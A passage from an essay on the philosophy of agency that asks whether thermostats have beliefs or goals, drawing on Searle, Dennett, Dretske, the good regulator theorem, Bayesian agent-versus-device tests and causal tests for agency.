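These cases better support the claim that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is useful than the claim that it is legitimate. If we hear that a guest believes the room is too cold, we can expect her to close the window, ask for a blanket or accept a hot drink, depending on what else she believes and wants. If we hear the same about a thermostat, we learn little more than that it will turn on the heat. McCarthy could answer that in both cases we learn what the system will do given its goal, but that is a small part of what we learn about the guest.

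### Searle's objection

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacks the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. In his main argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols. The answers that leave the room look like a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. His argument about the thermostat is much shorter:

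1. The study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not.
2. McCarthy's theory implies that a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense as people.
3. A theory that denies the facts from which its subject starts is false.
4. Therefore McCarthy's theory is false.

Searle thinks a thermostat isn't even a candidate for having beliefs, though he says openly that he is asserting this without argument. He asks the reader to think about what a real belief involves. It has content that can be true or false, and it has a "direction of fit", since a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire. Beliefs can also be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. Searle suggests that we talk as if thermostats had beliefs because tools are extensions of our own purposes.

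He also has an objection that doesn't depend on our intuitions about thermostats. A theory of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. If thermostats have beliefs, minds are everywhere and the theory cannot explain the difference.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that Searle had misunderstood him. He said he had never claimed that telephones and light switches have beliefs, only that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful when this is the best way to express what someone knows about it, as in his example of the child with the candle. He also compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. A number system should include them even though nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a set with one member, and a theory of belief should likewise cover the simple cases.

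McCarthy's criteria exclude some things, which answers the charge that the mind would be everywhere. Searle quoted him as saying that "most machines capable of problem solving" have beliefs, and then applied this to most of the machines in a room. The comparison with numbers also weakens the point about anxious and dogmatic beliefs, since a limiting case can lack features that other cases have, just as zero is a number even though we cannot divide by it.

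But the comparison assumes that thermostats and people differ only in degree, which Searle denies. The thermostat has something like the two directions of fit, since the strip's position should match the room and the room should match the dial. Searle would say that this "should" exists only for the people who make and use the device.

### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation,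 and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to get what it wants based on what it believes.

Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He denies that this includes everything, and uses a lectern as an example of what it excludes. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit, so the strategy gave us no new power to predict.

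Dennett calls talk of a thermostat's beliefs and goals a handy crutch for people with little mechanical aptitude, which engineers can do without. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, agree that we could say its goal is to keep the room at a fixed temperature, but see no benefit in doing so because its behaviour is so simple.

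Lightning is a harder case for Dennett. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Thinking this way helped the electrician work out how to protect Dennett's water pump. Yet lightning is only a causal process, like the avalanche, so one successful prediction can't make something a believer. Dennett therefore needs his requirement that a believer's behavior be "voluminously" predictable in this way, which excludes lightning.

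### The enriched thermostat

Dennett then asks what a thermostat's beliefs could be about. We might grant it half a dozen, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but it has no concept of heat or a boiler. He therefore replaces these words with letters, so that the device believes only that the A is too F, and that to make the A less F it should do K. If we connected the same mechanism to a different sensor and effector, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train without any internal change, so nothing inside it determines that its states are about temperature.

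Next he gives the thermostat more ways of finding out about the temperature. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Then he has it choose the boiler's fuel, buy the fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each state now has many possible causes and many uses in further reasoning.

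We can no longer expect this device to work if we connect it to a train, which has no shivering occupants or weather stripping. Its information about Winnipeg wouldn't help it control the train's speed either. With each addition, fewer interpretations of the device's states fit, until practically only one remains and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Dennett notes that other interpretations always remain possible in principle. Even a person moved to an exact replica of the Earth would not notice the difference.

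Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat turns into a system that really represents the world around it. Thermostats and people differ in degree, but the difference is so great that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about a person's inner workings. He cites McCarthy's cipher analogy in support, since a longer text can be deciphered in fewer ways.

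Searle had already rejected a similar argument, that a computer might understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. He replied that the person in the Chinese room could also control the robot, receiving some symbols from the camera and sending out others that moved the legs, without knowing anything about the camera or the legs. Dennett holds that an internal state is a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour, so he would not expect to find understanding in any one component. His argument shows how the outside world can narrow down what a state is about, but it doesn't refute the view that a state could play this role without meaning anything to the system.

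### Whether belief is only a matter of convenience

If belief depends on a strategy of prediction, whether something has beliefs may seem to depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett discusses a version of this objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could predict every movement of our bodies from physics alone, as engineers can predict what a thermostat will do. They wouldn't need to ascribe beliefs to us, so it might seem that from their point of view we had none.

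Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements of his fingers and voice, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians would overlook what all these movements have in common.

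He also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision of the drive. To the Martian, the human's success would look like magic. Dennett concludes that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

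*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* supports this answer but finds weaker ones elsewhere in Dennett's work. He sometimes justifies talk of beliefs by our ignorance of the underlying chemistry, and often writes as if no justification were needed, which makes it easy to credit thermostats with beliefs. The better justification is that explaining behavior by beliefs and wants reveals patterns that a chemical explanation would miss. An animal may dig, climb and beg at different times, with no movement in common, but each time it wants food and does what it thinks will get it.

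The objection that attributing beliefs is merely convenient therefore fails for people and animals. A thermostat's behavior also follows a real pattern, but a description of its feedback loop already captures that pattern, and "belief" adds only a familiar word. This is because thermostats are so simple, and it would be true however intelligent the observer was.

Dennett thinks that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, two descriptions of them may work equally well, and there is then no fact about which is right. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's paper was published, McCarthy suggested that Dennett's justification might be too pragmatic. He wanted more analysis of how a physical system represents its beliefs.

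### Why the strip controls the switch

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske asks whether a thermostat's metal strip controls the heater because of what the strip indicates. The strip indicates the temperature in the sense that its curvature depends reliably on the temperature.

The heater came on at nine last night because the strip cooled and closed a contact. That doesn't explain why the strip's bending switches on a heater rather than ringing a bell or doing nothing. It switches on a heater because a designer, who knew that the strip indicates temperature, wired it to the switch. The fact that the strip indicates temperature helps explain the wiring, but only because the designer knew it.

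In an animal that learns, what an internal state indicates can shape what it causes without a designer. Suppose that a young bird eats a foul-tasting butterfly and afterwards avoids any that look like it. A brain state that indicates the wing pattern now makes the bird turn away, because it indicates that pattern and the butterfly that had it tasted foul. On Dretske's account, what the state indicates explains the bird's behaviour in its own right, which is why the state counts as a belief. The state can also be false, as when the bird avoids a harmless species that looks the same. Dretske doesn't extend this account to fixed reflexes, because their wiring is due to selection among the animal's ancestors rather than to anything the animal itself has learned.

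A thermostat that learns may pass this test. Suppose a device has motion sensors in several rooms, none of which initially affects the heater. Every evening the householder comes in through the hall and turns the dial up. After some weeks, the device switches the heater on as soon as something moves in the hall. In another house, the same model might have come to rely on the garage sensor instead. The hall sensor came to control the heater because it indicates that somebody is home, without an engineer connecting the two.

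Engineers chose the learning rule and decided that the householder's adjustments count as corrections. That bears on whose goal the device pursues, but it doesn't distinguish the device from the bird, since evolution gave the bird its learning rule and its dislike of bitter food. Many thermostats learn much less. One that only records how long the room takes to warm up adjusts a number within a connection that an engineer made. Dretske's criterion therefore seems to separate some thermostats from others, rather than machines from animals.

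If a factory copied the trained device's settings into a new one, the two would behave identically, but only the first would have learned the connection. Oddly, Dretske's account would therefore credit only the first with a belief. Dennett's would treat them alike, because the intentional stance predicts both equally well. Dennett's answer seems better for predicting what the new device will do, but Dretske's better explains how the connection came about.

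### Comparing the evidence for agent and device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose a way to calculate which stance to take toward a system. An observer records the system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of description. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description specifies a goal and derives the outputs from a plan for achieving it.

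The observer begins with a set of possible devices and gives each a weight, w, before seeing any evidence. Each device d assigns a probability to the outputs that actually occurred. The weighted sum of these probabilities measures how well the hypothesis "device" does as a whole:

M_device = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

The sum for agents runs over possible goals. For each goal u, a planner works out which actions have the highest expected value, with future rewards counting for less than immediate ones. Because real agents make mistakes, the model assumes that an agent takes a best action most of the time and another action otherwise. This gives a probability π_u for the observed outputs, and

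M_agent = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

If the observer considers the two hypotheses equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

One way to set the weights is to favour short descriptions by giving a description of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. A falling stone then counts as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that picks moves without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

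Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge". We can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the setting. Suppose, for illustration, that each description takes 40 bits and predicts every switch correctly. Each has the weight 2^−40, so the odds are 1 to 1 and the probability of "agent" is 50%. Ten more years of observation wouldn't change the odds, because every correct prediction supports both descriptions equally. If the agent description were 7 bits shorter, the odds in its favor would be 2^7, or 128, to 1, and its probability would be about 99.2%. Writing the descriptions in a slightly different language could easily make that much difference.

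The enriched thermostat would soon stop being a borderline case. Ten yes-or-no sensors have 1,024 possible combinations of readings, so a table with one yes-or-no response to each takes 1,024 bits. A cleverly written rule might be much shorter, but a description of the goal of keeping the room comfortable hardly gets longer when we add a sensor.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in front of it. Four possible moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations and about 10^14 possible sets of rules. An agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons. The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of M_device and M_agent, so lower is better and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. The odds follow from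 the published figures.

| Movement of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | over 250 million to 1 for device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | over 30 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
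| Heads for one balloon, then turns off to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | about 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | about 12 to 1 for device |

The published figures for the wall-following triangle are slightly inconsistent, so the table gives the more cautious odds. Most of the results match what an onlooker would probably say. The slow trip to the blue balloon is especially convincing, because the method detects a goal even when the system pursues it badly. Neither description works for random movement, since guessing among four moves for 100 steps would score 138.6, which is better than both.

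Whether the triangle that changes its target counts as an agent depends heavily on which agents the observer considers. The agent score of 30.3 assumes that agents occasionally switch goals. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the score rises to 92.1, and the method classifies the same movement as a device's at odds of about a trillion to 1. Even odds this large are relative to the alternatives on the observer's list.

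The choice of weights also affects the result. If the possible devices include every computer program, some of them contain a planner, so the shortest device description can exceed the agent description by at most the length of that planner. Penalising slow programs avoids this, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time spent planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the weights of the agents to compensate. They call the result a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

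The triangle itself had no goals either. The experimenters could make it follow any sequence of moves, and the calculation used only those moves. The result shows which description fits the behaviour, as Dennett would want, but doesn't answer Dretske's question of how the behaviour came about.

### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by the AI researcher David Abel and colleagues, generalises the point about the observer's choices. In the definition they use, a system has agency if and only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that we can judge each condition only relative to a frame of reference, meaning a set of prior commitments about how to measure it, and that other definitions of agency would also depend on such a frame.

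We can draw the thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall, or include the heater and the wiring. If we also include the householder, changes to the setting come from inside the system rather than outside it. We can also describe the goal in different ways, as a warm room or as a certain curvature of the thermostat's metal strip. A candle held near the thermostat can bend the strip to that curvature while the room stays cold.

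*Agency in Physics* (2020) finds a similar dependence in the way physicists talk. When they say that a gas gets hotter if we compress it, they treat the compression as something we may do at any time and ignore whatever caused us to do it. On this view, "agency" refers to a way of describing events that leaves out some of the physical links between them. We do the same when we say a bedroom is warm because someone turned the dial, without saying why they turned it.

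Agency can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Similarly, once we have fixed the boundary and the goal, whether the thermostat regulates the room is a matter of fact. The comparison is imperfect because physics has an agreed rule for converting speeds between frames, but there is no such rule for goals.

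Some researchers define agency in ways that exclude thermostats. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes the thermostat as a "delegated system" rather than an agent, because it compares the temperature with a set point but cannot weigh how much the difference matters in the situation. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) calls thermostats agent-like only in a broad and metaphorical sense, and reserves agency for systems that deliberate using a model of the world. A thermostat has no such model on its own, although the thermostat and the householder together do.

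## What cognition adds: internal models, planning and learning

An internal model is a state or structure inside a system that stands for features of its surroundings and is used by the system to choose what to do. A taxi's navigation computer has a map of the city, and the dog that goes round through the garden presumably has something like a map of the house. A thermostat seems to work without a model, but some researchers have argued that nothing can control its surroundings well without one. If they are right, the thermostat is more like the dog than it appears.

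### The good regulator theorem

Engineers often begin by modelling what they want to control, such as the air traffic around New York, but they used to consider this optional. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that it was necessary, for brains as well as machines.

In their account, an event in a system and the regulator's response to it together determine an outcome. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the wind and the bird's angle vary, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the good outcome is a hit. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

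H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy as low as possible.

The proof assumes that the events have fixed probabilities, that the regulator gives each response a probability which may depend on the event, and that the event and response together determine the outcome. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

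For example, suppose a room has cold nights, mild days and parties equally often, and its regulator can heat the room, do nothing or open the window. The table gives the resulting temperatures.

| Disturbance | Heat | Do nothing | Open the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold night | 20 °C | 15 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild day | 25 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Party | 30 °C | 25 °C | 20 °C |

A regulator that always does nothing leaves the room at 15, 20 or 25 °C equally often, so the temperature has an entropy of about 1.58 bits. One that always opens the window leaves it at 10 °C a third of the time and 20 °C otherwise, which lowers the entropy to about 0.92 bits. A regulator that heats on cold nights, does nothing on mild days and opens the window for parties keeps the room at 20 °C, so the entropy is zero.

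Suppose the regulator heats on only half of the cold nights but handles mild days and parties correctly. The room is then at 20 °C five times out of six and at 15 °C one time in six, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. Making the more common outcome even more common always lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator never lets the same disturbance lead to different outcomes by chance. If several responses to a disturbance lead to the same outcome, we can keep one and drop the others without changing the entropy. This leaves a rule with exactly one response to each disturbance, which is the theorem's conclusion.

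### Why the theorem proves less than its title

On a mild day, doing nothing and opening the window both leave the room at 20 °C. A regulator that chooses between them at random is as successful as any other, but its response is not a function of the disturbance. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist and call them "unnecessarily complex", so their theorem covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators. They nevertheless conclude that the brain must model its environment, although a brain is unlikely to be either optimal or as simple as possible.

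The word "model" also means less here than it seems to. Our regulator could open the window on mild days as well as for parties, and its responses would then not even distinguish the two. If there were no cold nights, it could leave the window open permanently. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem would still count such a constant response as a model. Even the full rule specifies only what the regulator should do. It doesn't include what would happen if someone opened the window on a cold night, which we would expect a model to supply.

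Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, because a system that kept the room at a constant 35 °C would score perfectly. Conant and Ashby mention other measures, including whether each outcome falls within a set of good ones, but their proof uses entropy.

An ordinary thermostat is not optimal, because it turns on the heater only after the room has cooled. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it inferior to regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance. They give the example of a cow in ice-cold wind. Its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has already detected the cold. The control centre in the brain that responds to falling blood temperature is only a backup. A heating system with an outdoor sensor can likewise respond to cold before the room cools.

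### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result that holds for every good regulator, but they use different definitions of "good" and "model". They assume that time passes in steps and that nothing happens by chance. The agent has an internal state, which determines its next action and changes with what it senses. An observer chooses a "good set", the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of combinations, which they call a regulating set, that the system never leaves once inside.

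In a simple example, a room warms by one degree at each step while its heater is on and cools by one degree while it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and leaves it as it is at 20 °C. The observer counts anything from 19 to 21 °C as good. If the room starts at 19 °C with the heater on, it warms to 20 °C and then 21 °C. The heater then goes off, the room cools to 20 °C and then 19 °C, and the cycle repeats. The regulating set has four members: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

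The observer can now ascribe beliefs to the thermostat. When the heater is on, the regulating set allows only 19 or 20 °C, so the observer interprets the thermostat as believing that the temperature is 19 or 20. When the heater is off, the ascribed belief is "20 or 21". These beliefs must also change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 °C and heats it for one step should expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then shows 21, the heater goes off and the belief becomes "20 or 21", which is consistent with the reading. If the sensor shows 20, the heater stays on and the belief remains "19 or 20". This is less precise than the reading, but the definition allows an agent to forget.

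According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently and always imply that its goal is met. Our thermostat therefore never "believes" that the room is too cold, whereas McCarthy ascribed that belief to his. The theorem also covers an organism that regulates its own body temperature, but the model is still a model of the organism's environment.

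The proof is so general that it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief the observer ascribes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs about a crime change with each clue and witness, and whose next step depends on those beliefs. Many systems fall between the two. Having a model in this sense therefore cannot distinguish a thinking system from others. How much the ascribed beliefs vary with the system's state, and how closely they follow what is happening, could distinguish it, but Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of this.

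The models are the observer's because the observer has to decide where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and which regulating set explains its success. The good set might come from the designer's specification if the agent is a robot, or represent a biologist's hypothesis about evolution if it is an animal. An observer who thought a thermostat was meant to maximise heating bills would ascribe different norms to it. But an interpretation works only if the system's dynamics support it. Virgo and colleagues compare this to Dennett's view that the patterns behind the intentional stance are real.

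They also conclude, contrary to Conant and Ashby, that an engineer has no general reason to begin by building a model, since the model may be trivial.

### What competence at many goals requires

A thermostat has one kind of goal. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what follows if an agent can pursue many. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate, with limited error, of how likely each action is to move the world from one state to another.

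A goal here is a sequence of steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is its number of steps. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The world must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to observe each state completely and reach it from any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another must not change over time.

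Under these conditions, an observer who knows only how the agent would act, given each goal, can work out the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of depth 101 and at most 0.01 for goals of depth 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if the goals are deep enough.

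The proof treats the agent's choices like bets. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. We tell the robot to push it ten times, and let it choose at the start whether it will succeed if the door opens more than six times or if it opens at most six times. "More than six" has a 65% chance, so a competent robot chooses that. If we replace six with seven, "more than seven" has only a 38% chance, and the robot should switch to "at most seven". An observer who sees that switch can conclude that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pushes would narrow the range.

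Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the result of their next action need no world model. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, so we can't infer the probabilities from its choices. The theorem therefore gives us no reason to think a thermostat has a world model, since a thermostat doesn't pursue sequences of goals.

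They tried the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The models recovered from the agents' behaviour were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The original proof requires the agent to see the whole state of the world, which real agents rarely do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this restriction. Goyal and Yadav remove it in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* for cases where an observer can repeatedly reset the agent and probe it again.

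Another limit is harder to remove. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to build a model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan, as Richens and colleagues stress. A giant table listing the right move for every goal and situation would contain the same information. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* argues that no realistic agent could store such a table, because it would need an entry for every variation in weather, bus delays, timing and goals. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to contain something more compact, though not necessarily something it consults like a map.

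### Using a model to plan

Planning means using a model to compare actions before taking any of them. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* gives the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Suppose the chance of rain is 80%, exercise is worth +5 and getting wet is worth −10. Walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The bus is the better choice if its expected value is above −3. Hardly anyone calculates this, but people do imagine both journeys and prefer one.

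The paper uses Russell and Norvig's ranking of agents to show how planning differs from simpler kinds of control. A simple reflex agent, such as a thermostat or a robot vacuum that turns whenever it hits something, applies a fixed rule to what it senses now. A vacuum that keeps track of where it has been has a model and can avoid cleaning the same spot twice, but it may still follow fixed rules. A robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that arrives on time is planning. If it also weighs time against cost and comfort, it is doing roughly what the person did about the bus.

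### A heater that cools

*Discovering Agents* by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Applying this test does not require looking for a model inside the system. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit passes the test because it would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

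Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. Heading right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and heading left with a probability of 30%. Now suppose the ice changes and the mouse slips 75% of the time. Its best choice is then to head left, because it will probably slide to the right. The mouse passes the test if it changes its policy once it has had a chance to learn about the change in the ice.

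The same method can identify the mouse's goal. If an experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice. When its position does matter, the mouse adapts to changes in where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues infer that the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

They imagine replacing the thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 15 °C, so it switches the cooler on. The room gets colder, which keeps the cooler on. The room in our earlier calculation exchanges 100 W with the outside for each degree of difference, so when it is 0 °C outside, a cooler that removes 1,000 W would bring the room down to −10 °C. On a hot day, when cooling would help, the thermostat would leave the cooler off. It cannot detect that its action now has the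 opposite effect, so it fails the test.

If the designers had known that the device would cool rather than heat, though, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it would therefore have adapted, so Kenton and colleagues count that system as an agent. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. Dretske's explanation of why the strip controls the switch also depended on what the designer knew.

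This seems right about the thermostat, but much of the larger system's agency comes from the engineers in it, who were already agents. The idea is more informative when something other than a person creates the system. For example, natural selection has adapted the behaviour of many animals that cannot adapt it themselves.

A small addition would change the verdict by letting the thermostat adapt to the cooler. Suppose the thermostat checks, an hour after switching its device on, whether the room has become warmer. If the room has become colder, the thermostat reverses its rule and from then on switches the device on only when the room is too hot. To do so, it has to store one fact about the world, whether its output warms or cools the room, and use it to choose what to do. That stored fact is an internal model, though about the smallest possible.

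So the causal test identifies something that an ordinary feedback loop lacks, but a system may need very little to pass it. Kenton and colleagues think Orseau's comparison of descriptions has trouble with systems that have only two or three possible behaviours, because a description in terms of goals can hardly be shorter than a list of those behaviours. The causal test still gives a definite answer for such systems, because we can ask whether their behaviour would change.

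Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables we include. If we left the cheese out of our description, for example, the test would identify the mouse's position as the goal.

### Reflexes and habits

A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick. The leg would still kick if kicking started to set off an alarm, so the reflex fails the causal test. The person can adapt by moving the leg out of reach, but that is a different behaviour, so only the person passes the test.

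Some reflexes are less rigid. When we turn our head, a reflex turns our eyes the other way to keep the image steady. If someone starts wearing glasses that magnify, the eyes have to turn further, and over time the reflex adjusts. It adapts to a change in what eye movements achieve, without the person deciding or even noticing. Under a strict reading of the test, the reflex would be an agent in its own right. We can accept that if "agent" means only a system that adapts in this way, but then a person contains many agents, and we still have to distinguish the person from them.

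Whether a habit passes the test can depend on how long we wait. A driver in a hired car with the indicator and wiper levers swapped may turn on the wipers when she means to indicate. She may make the same mistake at the next three junctions, although she knows about the levers. After a week, she gets it right without thinking. Her habit fails the test over an afternoon but passes it over a week, while the driver herself could have adapted at once by paying attention.

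In *Discovering Agents*, the mouse learns from repeated trials, and the experimenter looks at its policy only after it has stopped changing. This convention is reasonable, and the driver's habit passes the test under it. But the test therefore cannot show whether she controlled her movement at a particular junction. When she indicates correctly out of habit on an ordinary day, the fact that her hand would have gone to the same place in another car seems a poor reason to deny that she did it.

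A system can also pass the test for one kind of change and fail it for another. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map will adapt if we move the sofa so that driving forward from the door no longer takes it to the window. If we swap the wires to its left and right wheels, it will probably go the wrong way. A person would cope with both changes, and with many others. Systems can therefore meet the test to different degrees, depending on how many kinds of change they can adapt to.

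### Levels and profiles

Several accounts treat agency as a matter of degree. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), begin with a small robot that moves among cylinders on a table and sets upright any that have fallen over. They call it an agent because it has representations of how things are, motivations that specify how things should be, and the ability to act on both when the two don't match. These criteria are deliberately undemanding because List and Pettit want to show that organisations such as companies can meet them too.

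Taken literally, List and Pettit's account of agency also fits a thermostat. Its strip represents the current temperature, its dial sets the target, and it acts on the difference. But they also expect an agent's attitudes to meet standards of rationality, such as fitting the evidence and being consistent with each other. The robot has to keep track of many cylinders and might lose count of them or try to right one that is already standing. A thermostat has only one reading and one target, so it has little to be inconsistent about.

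Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies apes and children, distinguishes four levels in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). He uses living animals to illustrate what their ancestors may have been like:

- Lizards are goal-directed agents. They pursue prey flexibly and can hold back when they detect danger.
- Squirrels and other mammals are intentional agents, which can consider several possible actions before choosing one, and monitor how it goes.
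- Great apes are rational agents, which also understand causes and can reflect on their own decisions.
- Humans are socially normative agents. They form joint goals with others and regulate themselves by shared standards.

At each step, Tomasello adds a layer of control or extends control to a group. He does not count the simplest animals, such as nematode worms, as agents, because he thinks they respond to stimuli without directing their behaviour at a goal. By that standard, the sponge larva would probably not be an agent either.

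Chai and Railton do count the larva. They reject a single ranking and instead give each system a profile across seven capacities, each treated as a separate dimension. The table applies their definitions to three simple systems. Chai and Railton describe the larva and the vacuum cleaner only briefly and do not rate them on each capacity, so several entries are open to argument.

| Capacity | Thermostat | Sponge larva | Robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map |
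|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Temperature only | Light, threats, places to settle | Layout of the room, dust level |
| Goal-directedness | Directs heat at a set temperature | Directs swimming at finding a place to anchor | Directs its cleaning at dust |
| Expectation | None | None apparent | Slight, through the map |
| Decision-making | Switches by a fixed rule | Swims, dodges or settles, probably by fixed responses | Starts and stops as dust varies |
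| Planning and self-monitoring | None | No planning | Slight, if it uses the map to choose a route |
| Learning | None | None apparent | Learns the map |
| Autonomy | Runs unattended once set | Needs no outside control | Runs unattended at a task set by others |

The vacuum cleaner does at least as well as the thermostat in every row, but the vacuum cleaner and the larva can't be ranked this way. The vacuum cleaner learns and the larva apparently doesn't, but the larva finds its own way through open water and needs nobody to charge it. To say which is more of an agent, we would have to decide how to weigh learning against autonomy, and the list gives us no way to do that.

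The profile also shows why learning matters so much to Chai and Railton. An agent that acts on an expectation finds out whether it was right, so it can learn from each action. They cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it played better as they removed human guidance. The thermostat also keeps receiving feedback, but uses it only to correct the room's temperature, so after ten winters it still responds to a cold evening as it did at the start.

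### Whether a line is needed

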